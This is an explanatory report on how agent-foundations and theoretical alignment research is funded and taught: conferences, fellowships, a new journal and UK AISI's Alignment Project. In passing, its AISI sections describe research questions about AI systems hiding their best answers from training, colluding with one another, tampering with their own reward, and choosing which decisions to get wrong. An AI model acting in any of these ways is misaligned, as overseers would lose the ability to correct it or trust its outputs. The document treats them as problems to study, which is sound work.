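The conference is an "unconference", which means that participants can propose and lead sessions themselves. This suits theorists with half-finished ideas, because they do not have to persuade a programme committee first. Participants can follow every track, one or none. Tickets are free, and people can apply for help with travel and accommodation, which matters to researchers with no employer to pay their expenses. In 2024, however, one of the organisers told a disappointed applicant that the conference had received many more applications than it could accept.

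The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place on 25–29 August 2025 and again attracted more than 100 people. According to *Announcing ILIAD2*, authors whose papers passed an initial review would be invited to give featured talks. The organisers added two subjects to the four they had advertised in 2024, making agent foundations one of six. The new subjects were scalable oversight and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot errors. The conference's home page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, lists 14 confirmed attendees. At least six of them study how neural networks learn or what happens inside them. Wentworth and Andrew Critch, who has written about the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, represented the theory of agency. The list is at best a rough guide to what the conference covered, because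 anyone could lead a session.

The organisers planned the third conference, AENEID, for 150 to 200 people on 3–7 August 2026. According to their announcement, they kept the same six subjects, free tickets and participant-led sessions.

### The proceedings

The first issue of the proceedings contains nine papers from the 2024 conference. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel were pleased with the quality but acknowledged that the issue took more than eight months to appear, when they thought two should be the maximum. They also acknowledged that people often reviewed work outside their expertise, because everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others assigned at random.

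For ODYSSEY, they offered reviewers $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one. They also offered $100 to one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a "reviewer abstract", a public account of what the paper does, its weaknesses and who might want to read it. Riedel told a reader that the proceedings would usually consider a paper if its topic was worth studying and no other venue could review it much better. This rules out almost all interpretability research, which already has good journals. Riedel also welcomed the idea of a paper comparing the many definitions of "agent", which a conventional journal might reject as unoriginal.

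The organisers later published the reviewer abstracts for three ODYSSEY papers, one about agency and two about neural networks. They chose these three to show what a reviewer abstract can do, so the proportion does not indicate the mix of topics in the rest of the volume.

In the paper about agency, Abram Demski makes a new attempt at tiling proofs because he was dissatisfied with the strong assumptions behind his earlier ones. He sets out more detailed conditions for a "fair" decision problem, using a framework that divides the world into the agent's interior, its boundary and its environment. Fairness requires, among other things, that the agent can send messages to itself at other moments. An agent that can advise its later self has less reason to rewrite it. Demski proves that in certain fair problems, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself as long as it has faith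 that it will follow its own advice. A second theorem gives conditions under which this faith is self-fulfilling.

Herrmann, who led the agent foundations track in 2024, wrote the reviewer abstract. He warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, that different instances of the agent must be able to recognise one another and coordinate, and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs disappointing. He thought the definition of fairness could be useful beyond this paper, because many ways of comparing decision theories assume the points in dispute.

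A funder could learn a good deal from these few paragraphs without following the proofs. They separate the conceptual contribution from the mathematical one. But Herrmann is close to the field, so he is better placed to judge the details than to give an independent opinion on whether the research programme is worth funding.

In *Research Reflections*, Demski says that writing his conference paper over the summer unexpectedly brought several ideas together. He had admired Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames from a slight distance, but now saw it as the beginning of a calculation he wanted to finish. The paper's original idea came from a conversation with Garrabrant, so the conference mainly gave Demski a reason to write it up. He thinks the result leaves much to be desired but improves on his earlier paper.

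One of the papers on neural networks shows that very wide, untrained networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs if their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero. Such a network behaves much like a random function. The paper proposes a version of a conjecture by the Alignment Research Center about the limits of interpretability, which is that if such a network nevertheless has a property that would be extremely rare by chance, its structure ought to contain a concise explanation. The other paper models a network dividing a limited capacity between skills for single tasks and general skills. In the model, general skills appear abruptly once the network is large enough. The reviewer complained that the paper does not explain why.

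### A journal for alignment

*An Alignment Journal*, by managing editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced a permanent journal called *Alignment* early in 2026. The journal will focus at first on conceptual and theoretical research, and the editors list the theory of agents as their first example. They want papers that deserve more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but would struggle at a machine learning conference, for instance because they do not improve a benchmark score. The advisory board includes Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, and Geoffrey Irving, now of Resolution. The editors had enough money for the first year and expected to accept submissions from April at the earliest.

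A later post, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, describes the editors' plans for reviewing, which build on the ODYSSEY experiment. One possible pay scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for the reviewer abstract. A sound review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600 without the abstract. The editors think an average of about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, compared with about $850 for ODYSSEY, because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Some reviewers, such as UK government researchers and foreign students on certain visas, could only direct the money to a charity.

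At the moment, a theorist who posts a paper on a forum depends on whoever happens to read it, and only a few popular posts get close scrutiny. The journal would look for reviewers with the right background, including people outside alignment, and ask them to check the proofs and arguments. Authors could still post drafts online but could not publish the same paper in another journal. The editors note that workshop papers do little for anyone's career. An accepted journal paper would have a permanent identifier and count as a formal publication, which a theorist could show to a university or a public research council.

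The journal may suit some kinds of agent foundations work better than others. A commenter argued that the main questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would accept speculative work that was not yet clear even to its author. Riedel saw little point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, but worried that a good editor for each subject would be hard to find and that even a slight reputation for softness could damage a new technical journal. Riedel suggested that supporters of philosophy compile a list of model papers. The commenter said the list would include Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of updateless decision theory.

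Another reader objected to the name, writing that much foundational work is not about matching an AI system's values to human ones. Some of the reader's own research asks which systems would be safe for other reasons, such as restraint in pursuing their goals. The editors' stated scope would include such work, but an author who knew only the name might not realise it.

### Sydney and other meetings

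The University of Sydney hosted a longer programme on the mathematics of AI safety from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised it for mathematicians who wanted to contribute but did not know where to begin. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* lists 30 entries. Twelve were about singular learning theory, neural networks or how to train them. Eleven were by Vanessa Kosoy, Marcus Hutter or Cole Wyeth, whose subjects included ideal agents. Three of Kosoy's talks were mainly about prediction and learning in general, so strictly only eight were on the theory of agency. The other seven entries covered topics such as AI policy, cryptography and evaluations.

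Agency thus had a substantial place in the programme, but it depended on three people, and Kosoy gave seven of the talks. One applied the mathematics of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to Newcomb's paradox, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs based on that prediction. Two more introduced "formal computational realism", with which Kosoy tries to correct a limitation of standard models of agents, including AIXI. These models define an agent's beliefs and goals in terms of its own actions and perceptions, so the agent might be as satisfied with a faked camera image as with the real scene. Kosoy's framework instead defines goals in terms of an objective reality, which it treats as information about the results of computations.

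Wyeth gave a series of lectures on Solomonoff induction and reflective oracles, a tool that lets agents reason about others like themselves. Mathematicians who came to Sydney to learn about neural networks could therefore also hear about a problem that MIRI had worked on a decade earlier. Other speakers included Chris Olah of Anthropic, who talked about interpretability, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who talked about building trust in AI systems that might be adversarial.

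Carnegie Mellon University hosted conferences specifically on agent foundations in 2025 and 2026. Other meetings have given the subject less attention. Irving (2025) advertised the UK AI Security Institute's invitation-only conference in London in October 2025 as a way to attract more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics, other areas of theory, and software verification. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, hosted more than 200 people at its *London Alignment Workshop 2026* in March. The discussions there covered interpretability, oversight, evaluations and governance, and many concerned practical standards for existing systems.

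### Salaries and the pull of learning theory

Conferences do not pay researchers' salaries. Open Philanthropy's grant for ODYSSEY came to at most $2,000 per participant, based on an attendance of at least 100. Demski could spend a summer on his ODYSSEY paper only because grants and donations already covered his living costs. Iliad addresses this by running programmes that pay people for longer. *Iliad’s Fall 2026 Programs* includes a three-month fellowship in London with an allowance of $6,000 a month for travel and housing.

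Sharing a field with learning theory also carries a risk for agent foundations, because young mathematicians who meet both groups at ILIAD may choose learning theory. The learning theorists at Timaeus received over $1.5 million from a single grant in 2025, while most agent foundations researchers raise money a year at a time. Learning theorists can also test their ideas on real networks, publish at more venues and apply for jobs at AI companies. The conference could therefore bring agent foundations a larger audience but leave it with fewer recruits.

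The organisers exclude work that other venues already review well. This reduces the risk within the proceedings by keeping space for papers on agency, but it cannot give anyone a reason to write them. Iliad could ask people who attended in 2024 what they work on now, to find out whether the conference draws people towards agent foundations or away from it.

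## Fellowships and mentorship programmes

No university offers a degree in agent foundations, so newcomers have to learn it some other way. Most of the research is free to read online, but a beginner cannot easily tell which results still matter or which assumptions researchers have since dropped. Fellowships and courses pay newcomers to spend a few weeks or months with people who know the subject, but that may only be enough time to catch up. After running Dovetail's first fellowship, Altair estimated that newcomers need about three months before they can start research.

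Most of these programmes cover the whole of technical AI safety, with agent foundations as a small part. In a discussion of AFFINE's funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), Sandy Tanwisuth, who has worked with several AI safety organisations, argued for a separate route into exploratory research. Tanwisuth considered experimental programmes such as MATS essential. But they reward results that are measurable now, and Tanwisuth feared that slower work would get too little support.

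### PIBBSS and the residency

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, ran its first summer fellowship in 2022. It paid 20 fellows $3,000 a month for 12 weeks to work with 14 mentors, after a six-week reading group on AI risk. Most fellows came from other fields, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics and philosophy. The organisers hoped that people who had studied intelligent behaviour in nature would notice things that alignment researchers had missed.

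PIBBSS's organisers judged that 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk, and had produced three to five long-term collaborations. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey considered it at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The organisers made their estimates within a year of the fellowship and without a comparison group, so they could see which fellows changed jobs or research topics but not how many would have done so anyway.

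Their main regret was that fellows had published too little. They suspected that fellows with academic careers preferred to write papers, which take longer than forum posts and so delayed criticism from other researchers. Fellows with little research experience also struggled and needed more structure.

The programme has since added a track on the risks of many AI systems interacting, which the Cooperative AI Foundation supports and describes in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. It has also added an affiliate programme for established researchers, which pays $6,000 to $10,000 a month for 6 to 12 months, according to Principles of Intelligence's *Connecting scientists*. That is closer to the length of support that Kidd thought exploratory researchers needed.

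In January 2026 PIBBSS and Iliad held a six-week residency in London for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. It paid residents $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Each resident was to write a research proposal with a mentor's help, but was not expected to finish any research. Iliad would then help them submit the proposal to funders such as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute. PIBBSS said it aimed for each project to receive 6 to 24 months of independent funding.

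The organisers listed 35 possible projects and marked 20 of them as more developed, some with existing teams that a resident might join. The 20 included projects on universal agents such as AIXI and on the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, but none on embedded agency, decision theory or tiling, so anyone who chose those subjects would have had to do more of the planning. The organisers also sought mentors who had connected deep mathematics with machine learning experiments, a description that fits learning theorists better than most agent foundations researchers. The residency's stated purpose was to help residents win funding, but Iliad does not appear to have published how many did.

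### The Iliad Intensive and Fellowship

Iliad replaced the residency with two programmes in 2026. The Intensive is a taught course lasting about a month. The Fellowship, which Iliad launched with Principles of Intelligence, is three months of research with a mentor. People who do very well in the Intensive may continue to the Fellowship.

The Intensive runs about 6.5 hours a day, five days a week, with a new subject each day. Sixteen people took the first one, in London in April. They received office space, weekday lunches and dinners, and $5,000 towards travel and housing. Iliad describes the Intensive as similar to ARENA, a course in the engineering side of alignment research, but with more mathematics and less coding. About 20 researchers helped write the materials, which include lecture notes and exercises with solutions and are now free to read.

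The published curriculum has 19 one-day modules. Five are about how machines learn, and others cover subjects such as interpretability, reinforcement learning, debate and hidden messages in AI output. One module covers agent foundations in the narrow sense. Participants have a day to study coherence arguments, Löb's theorem, tiling agents, logical induction, updateless decision theory and its relatives, and the thermodynamics of optimisation, or about an hour per topic.

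Three other modules cover the theory of agency in the broad sense. In one, participants work through exercises on AIXI, ending with a proof that it learns to do well in any environment where learning is possible. Another teaches two theories of shared concepts, Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents and Eisenstat's condensation. The third covers world models, the internal models that agents use to plan. Together with the agent foundations module, these take up four of the 19 days. A mathematician could use them to decide whether to study the subject further, but would need to learn considerably more before doing research in it.

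The first topic in the agent foundations module shows one risk of teaching so quickly. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could keep trading it around this cycle, charging a small fee for each swap, until it had no money left. Iliad concludes in its summary that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it had consistent preferences that a utility function could represent. A reader who had written a critique of this claim was surprised to see it stated as settled. An agent may have no preference at all between some pairs of options, so that no single utility function describes it. It can still avoid these losses if it never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down.

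Another reader accepted this point but thought the conclusion still applied to many practical tasks, where the measure of success, such as profit, ranks every outcome. This reader asked how an agent with gaps in its preferences would perform such tasks well. The dispute matters for safety because some researchers hope to use such gaps to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown. Someone who had spent only an hour on coherence might leave the course thinking a theorem rules such systems out. Because Iliad published its materials, specialists could point out the problem before the next cohort arrived.

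Iliad reports that the April participants largely liked the course and would recommend it. Some complained that the teaching was uneven, and others were not convinced by the choice of subjects. Iliad supports this account with selected testimonials, so outsiders cannot tell how common each opinion was.

Iliad has expanded its Intensives and its Fellowship quickly. It scheduled monthly Intensives from August to November, alternating between Berkeley and London, and a Fellowship from 7 September to 4 December. It then added three more Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December (Iliad, 2026). Iliad said it had enough good applicants to fill the places, and that people should join the field as early as possible because advanced AI may arrive soon.

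MIRI's leaders also believed that little time was left, and took this as a reason to stop funding agent foundations. Iliad can reach a different conclusion because it trains people for all of mathematical alignment, and some of them will choose subjects that produce results sooner. This argument is weaker for anyone who chooses agent foundations, because the last of the new cohorts finishes on 5 March 2027, and on Altair's estimate its members would only just be ready to begin by then. Iliad also says it wants to help start new research groups like Timaeus and Simplex, both of which study neural networks.

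### MATS, AI Safety Camp and SPAR

MATS is much larger than Iliad's programmes. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS has offered agent foundations intermittently since at least 2022, with mentors who had worked at MIRI or shared its concerns. John Wentworth taught in summer 2022 and Nate Soares in winter 2023. Vanessa Kosoy advertised a track in October 2023. Abram Demski had a stream in summer 2026 and another in the autumn programme, which runs from 28 September to 4 December.

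Demski's stream continues his work on trust. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, he argues that a safety method is only as good as the argument for it, and that nobody yet knows how to make such an argument for an agent. Engineers can usually rely on observed patterns, but an intelligent agent may break a pattern deliberately. He therefore starts with the simpler case of an agent that trusts itself and works towards that of a person trusting an AI system. He has also begun to guess what advice a finished theory would give engineers, and to look for experiments on current AI models that could follow from it. Each week, fellows meet him individually for an hour and as a group for two hours.

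His is the only agent foundations stream in the autumn theory track. The others include the Alignment Research Center's work on explaining neural networks, applications of singular learning theory, provable defences against attacks, and the moral status of AI systems. MATS also applies the label loosely. MATS's *Peter Henderson* lists "Agent Foundations" among the subjects of a Princeton professor who studies how AI agents behave on long tasks and why their abilities are so uneven. Counting mentors by label would therefore overestimate how much theory MATS teaches.

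MATS pays autumn fellows $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. It also provides $8,000 a month for computing, but this is of limited use to someone who mainly writes proofs. The programme's extension is more valuable to theorists, since a fellow who received the full extension would have more than a year with a mentor. The extension lasted four months in 2024 and now lasts 6 to 12. MATS says it accepted roughly 80 per cent of the fellows who applied for extensions in recent cohorts.

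MATS expects fellows in the theory track to finish with a paper, technical report, proof or similar output, and accepts that many will continue to improve it afterwards. It has not published separate results for agent foundations, and experiments on AI models account for much of the programme. Across all subjects, the 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 gave an average score of 9.2 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend MATS, and 8.1 for mentorship.

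Thomas Larsen's case shows how hard it is to decide what counts as success. He studied with Wentworth and Soares, and in a testimonial published by MATS he estimates that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. He says that without MATS he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism because he liked the mathematics. MATS gave him a deeper view of the whole problem, and he now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. MATS can fairly count him as a success, but a donor who wanted more infra-Bayesian theorists might not.

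AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work in teams on proposed projects, has also included agent foundations. Altair led a project there to find out whether he should mentor people. The participants spent most of their three months learning the background, which left little time for research. Altair still thought the project had helped them, and one participant continued to work with him part-time and joined his first paid fellowship.

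SPAR, which matches part-time researchers with remote mentors, advertised 137 projects for spring 2026. Many were about AI policy, biosecurity or experiments on language models. Xavier Poncini of Simplex offered one that borders on the theory of agency. Small networks trained to predict simple random processes develop an internal map of how likely each hidden state of the process is, and his project looks for similar maps in large language models. SPAR also listed several MIRI projects, but those led by MIRI's technical governance team concern chips, security and the verification of international agreements.

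### Dovetail's fellowships

Dovetail is the only one of these programmes devoted entirely to agent foundations. According to Altair's report on its first fellowship, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $60,000. Altair paid four fellows $25 an hour, and by mid-February 2025 he had spent about $24,000 on roughly 1,000 hours of their time. He spent a few thousand dollars more on a website, design, editing and talks. In practice the fellowship lasted three months, and it went well enough for him to extend it by four more months.

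In the first three months the fellows wrote four explanations of existing work, two posts with small original results and two posts of informal ideas, but no papers. Altair's explanation is that an experimental project can train a small model and produce a coherent paper within three months even if the result is disappointing, while a theoretical project can't do this unless the mentor already has half-solved problems to hand out. He also partly blamed himself, since he could think of people who had produced comparable results in that time.

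Altair gave the fellows projects that interested them, so all four worked on different things. They collaborated less than he had hoped, and he could not keep up with the technical details of every project. He wrote that he had not produced a result of his own in three years of research and was unsure how good a mathematician he was. His fellows gave him almost entirely positive feedback, but he pointed out that people often give time and money to leaders who do not deserve them.

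Unlike the PIBBSS organisers, Altair thinks alignment researchers publish too little in academic venues. He was open to the idea that aiming for papers would produce more results. The two views are partly compatible, because a rough forum post lets other specialists criticise an idea early, while a paper lets outsiders check a finished one. Dovetail's first fellows did not yet have anything to put in a paper.

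Dovetail had a grant for the next round from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder. It planned to recruit four to six people at a rate of £36,000 a year, or about £6,900 for ten weeks of full-time work, and to keep some of them for a year. Dovetail still expected results to take longer than ten weeks, but required a write-up at the end of that period. Altair and his co-leader planned to meet the group two to five times a week, which should reduce the problem of people working separately.

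The closing talks in early 2026 suggest that this round went further. One of Dovetail's proposed projects was to improve on a theorem about general agents by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. They proved that if an agent can achieve every goal in a certain wide set, its behaviour is enough to reconstruct its whole environment, so it must contain a model of that environment. According to Dovetail's programme, Santiago Cifuentes extended the result to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. Winter Cross spoke about why robust policies must have some internal structure, which is close to Dovetail's central question. Other talks introduced computational mechanics and examined whether rewards can express every goal.

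It is unclear from the ARIA round how much the extra time helped, because Dovetail had also changed its pay, leadership and fellows. The round is at least consistent with Altair's view that the first three months are mostly preparation. In *Research Fellowship (2026)*, Dovetail advertised another ten weeks in 2026 at the same rate for UK residents.

### AFFINE and the problem of teaching research

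AFFINE's seminar near Prague in spring 2026 had a budget of $179,520, or about $6,000 for each of its 30 participants, and a private donor paid for it. The organisers hoped to follow it with a year-long fellowship, and put the ideal budget for both at $1,616,120. A minimal version of both would cost about $240,000, with low stipends and rooms in a shared house in Blackpool for people who work on catastrophic risks. They estimated that the minimal version would deliver 70 per cent of the value of the ideal one, and the seminar alone 44 per cent. When a donor questioned these numbers, one organiser conceded that the estimate for very small budgets was probably too high.

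Johannes C. Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, had a more fundamental criticism of the plan. He thought it assumed that people would become good at research by studying the existing literature. His own students had either switched to an easier problem that did not matter much or escaped into reading and learning more mathematics. He wrote that linear algebra may be hard to learn but the path is clear, whereas a researcher has to continue when there is no obvious next step. He wanted AFFINE to say which mental skills this takes and how it would teach them. Wentworth's stream at MATS was the only programme he knew of that had seriously tried to teach them, and he thought even that taught only a fraction of what people need.

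Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the seminar, replied that the organisers knew about this problem. He thought people should first learn which approaches had failed and why, to avoid repeating them. Those who learned this best would have the rest of the year to acquire the other skills, though he did not expect most of them to succeed. Without money for the longer fellowship, AFFINE could deliver only the first part of this plan. Mayer's objection also applies to the Intensive, where participants solve exercises whose answers are already known.

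Mayer was one of AFFINE's 19 mentors, along with Demski and Kosoy. Some of the mentors took part only temporarily. Demski, who also had a stream at MATS that summer, gave a talk by video on the ways a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. When more people applied to the seminar than it could take, Bagiński and Roberts announced a remote version in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, though adding online places does not increase the number of mentors.

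Some participants in the theory seminar wanted to work in AI governance or public communication. The organisers first saw this as a flaw, but changed their minds when these participants told them the seminar had been much more useful than governance events. AFFINE now plans to include some people with these interests deliberately. According to Baginski, a second seminar will take place in southern Portugal in January 2027. The organisers also planned to study Wentworth's MATS stream and MIRI's old workshops, which suggests that they took Mayer's criticism seriously.

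### What happens to alumni

None of these programmes appears to have published how many alumni still do theoretical research a year later, or how many won further grants for it. Some alumni do continue. Bagiński was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, mentored by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI, and later created AFFINE. Altair was a fellow at MIRI and a scholar at MATS before he founded Dovetail. But people who start organisations are easier to find than those who returned to their old jobs, so these examples cannot give a success rate.

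Participants' ratings do not help much either. AFFINE's 9.1 out of 10 is close to the 9.2 MATS received in winter 2023–24, although only MATS expects participants to finish something concrete. Both scores probably reflect how much people enjoy spending time with others who share their interests.

Programmes could measure their effect better by asking applicants they narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected what they were working on two years later. The two groups would be similar at the start, so a large difference would probably be due to the programme. A single cohort of 4 or 16 is too small for this, but Iliad now runs several cohorts a year with one application form, so it could collect the necessary data fairly easily.

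### From a course to a grant

The table below shows roughly what Iliad's path would look like for a theorist starting in autumn 2026. The later cohorts are "fully funded", but Iliad did not state their exact allowance, so the allowance in the table is assumed to be the $6,000 a month that Iliad offers the cohort that began in September. The grant figures are the lower and upper rates of the affiliate programme at Principles of Intelligence.

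| Step | Dates | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive in Berkeley | 5–30 October 2026 | $5,000 for travel and housing |
| Gap | November 2026 | None |
| Fellowship in London or the San Francisco Bay Area | 1 December 2026 to 5 March 2027 | About $19,000 |
| Independent grant | 6 to 24 months from spring 2027 | $36,000 to $60,000 for 6 months; $144,000 to $240,000 for 24 |

The applicant has to decide quickly, because the deadline for the December Fellowship is 19 October, at the start of the third week of the course. If accepted, they would receive about $24,000 over five months, most of which would go on rent and travel in two of the world's more expensive places. They would then need a grant. A full round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months, so someone who applied on the last day of the Fellowship might not be paid until autumn 2027, unless they received a quick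 advance. The average Long-Term Future Fund grant in 2022 and early 2023, about $37,000, would cover only the shortest period in the table at the lowest rate.

A theorist would do better to apply for funding in January, halfway through the Fellowship. By then they would have had one day of formal teaching in agent foundations and about six weeks of research, so a funder would have to rely mostly on the proposal and the mentor's opinion.

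## The UK's Alignment Project and its search for established theorists

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tried to interest established researchers in alignment, whereas fellowships teach people who already care about alignment to do research. Its staff believe that progress needs experts in complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and other mature fields, most of whom have never worked on safety. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, to attract them. In the official call, *The Alignment Project*, AISI welcomed researchers who "may have never considered this topic before".

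AISI's London conference of 29–31 October 2025 had the same aim. Irving advertised it on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. He thought Lean users could make the software that safety depends on harder to attack, and write theorems about safety in a form that a computer can check. When a forum member asked why AISI also wanted complexity theorists, Irving referred them to AISI's research agenda.

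### Why a safety institute wants complexity theorists

Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem requires. They have long asked what a checker with little computing power can learn by questioning a far more powerful party it does not trust. People face the same difficulty when they supervise an AI system more capable than they are. AISI's staff have concentrated on supervising AI systems by having them debate each other.

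UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the gaps in prover-estimator debate, a recent version of debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator judges how likely each is to be true. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2025 that the prover's claims will mostly be correct in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its own strategy. But the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that it has a suitable strategy relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. AISI asks complexity theorists to weaken these conditions or prove that they are unavoidable.

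Learning theorists would have to show that training reaches the equilibrium. Economists and game theorists could examine whether the result holds when the AI system has options that nobody foresaw.

Even a complete proof would allow a small share of errors. If a system makes a million decisions with an error rate of one in a thousand, about a thousand will be wrong. Random errors may do little harm, but according to *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, the worst case is a model advanced enough to control which decisions it gets wrong. The team expects theoretical guarantees to be only one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

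Unlike MIRI, AISI's staff began with a method for training real models and looked for the missing steps in the argument that it works.

### Questions sorted by discipline

AISI divided its agenda into 11 areas so that specialists could go straight to their own subject. The areas run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* begins with information theory and cryptography, followed by complexity theory, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, and guarantees in reinforcement learning. The other five are cognitive science, interpretability, benchmarks, training methods, and AI control, which means preventing harm even from a system that tries to cause it.

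The staff wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that they deliberately chose areas they thought the safety community "currently underrates". An outside reader's *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". The table gives one question from each of four theoretical areas.

| Area | Sample question | Link to agency or incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | Can a debate be designed so that a system gains nothing by hiding its best answer from the training process? | Incentives: the system is trying to avoid being changed |
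| Economic and game theory | How much of one another's code must AI agents see before they cooperate, and how much must people see to discourage collusion? | Both |
| Probabilistic methods | How can researchers estimate the chance of behaviour too rare to find by sampling? | Indirect: a system might misbehave only when supervisors would miss it |
| Learning theory | Can a model of an agent that is part of its world avoid wire-heading, where the agent tampers with its own reward? | Agency |

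In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, AISI's staff suggest extending a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. Carroll asked how to pay someone without knowing everything they can do, and showed that the best contract pays a fixed share of the output. Suppose a landowner gives a farmer half the harvest. The landowner knows of one method, which yields £100 and costs the farmer £20, so the farmer would keep £30. The farmer will switch to another method only if it also leaves at least £30, so it must yield at least £60. The landowner therefore gets at least £30, whatever methods the farmer knows.

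The result assumes that nothing the farmer does can severely harm the landowner. But a farmer could ruin the soil for one enormous harvest, keeping to the contract while leaving the landowner much worse off. An AI system might have similar options, so AISI wants to know how the best arrangement changes when the person in charge must weigh the risk of harm against the system's usefulness.

### Agent foundations in the agenda

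The "Inner Alignment and Agent Foundations" section of UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks for a precise account of what an agent should believe, want and do, with proofs that remain valid after the agent learns, improves itself or interacts with other agents. This is close to the tiling problem. The section points out that existing models, such as AIXI, assume unlimited computing power, perfectly observed rewards or a clear line between the agent and its environment, none of which holds for advanced AI systems. AISI's staff hope that clear foundations would turn guesswork about alignment into "something we can prove (or falsify) before deployment".

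Several questions build on Kosoy's work, including one about traps, which are mistakes that an agent can never undo. Most guarantees about regret rely on the agent learning from its mistakes. Suppose a system's password is equally likely to be any of ten, the system locks forever after one wrong guess, and an agent earns one point for each step it spends inside. An agent that has to guess gets in one time in ten, so after T steps it is on average 0.9T points behind an agent that knew the password. Its regret per step stays at 0.9 however long it runs. AISI asks for an algorithm with a useful guarantee in worlds that contain traps and may not match any of the agent's hypotheses. A solution would probably have to compare the agent with a less well-informed one, or give it a safe way to learn the password.

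Related questions appear in other areas. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* includes a question about how to reason soundly under logical uncertainty, one of MIRI's original subjects. In the complexity theory area, UK AISI asks for a proof of the Alignment Research Center's conjecture about mathematical coincidences, a version of which appeared in a paper at the ODYSSEY conference. It also invites "moonshots" there and recommends a paper by Appel and Kosoy to people who want to attempt one.

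AISI was thus more welcoming to agent foundations than Open Philanthropy had been a few months earlier. But a place on the list did not guarantee funding, and the questions about agency are much less precise than those about debate. A complexity theorist can start immediately on whether one factor in a bound is necessary, while someone looking for the right formal language for limited agents that learn must first decide what would count as an answer. The agenda therefore helps outsiders most with debate, where AISI's own researchers had already worked out what to ask.

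### The first round

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 grants in February 2026. The success rate was about 7.5 per cent, roughly a fifth of the Long-Term Future Fund's rate in 2022 and early 2023. The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

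The fund had grown to £27 million by then. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute joined later, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000 (roughly $600,000), about 16 times the Long-Term Future Fund's average in the same period. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Part of each would go to university overheads, and some grants would pay for several people.

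Applicants had six weeks to submit a short proposal. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving theirs with a "research sponsor" from AISI, who took no part in the final assessment. The sponsor can help an economist or mathematician who knows little about alignment by explaining which version of a problem would be useful. UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theory and experiment.

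Every proposal also had to be "actionable", which UK AISI's *How to apply* defines as having clear, tangible outputs that could contribute to practical uses, policy or safer AI systems. Applicants had to consider the needs of industry or regulators. Research papers were acceptable outputs, so a theorem could qualify. But a theorist who shared Soares's view that individual theorems do not prevent particular failures would find this criterion hard to meet.

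The rules also favoured people with established careers. A lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation that would receive the money, so most PhD students could not lead a project. AISI would usually find a host for independent researchers. It warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of having delivered relevant work.

### Three of the grants

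AISI described three projects to show the range of its choices, so they are not a representative sample. Two concern agency or incentives and the third concerns how neural networks learn, but none is agent foundations in the narrow sense.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on designing rules and incentives for AI systems. The agenda had cited their earlier research as a source of useful tools, so they are the kind of people AISI hoped to recruit. They will model how a system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time. They will also study "memory design", which is possible because developers can choose what an AI system remembers and forgets. Demski's example of the agent that presses a button twice without remembering the first press shows how forgetting can change what an agent should do.

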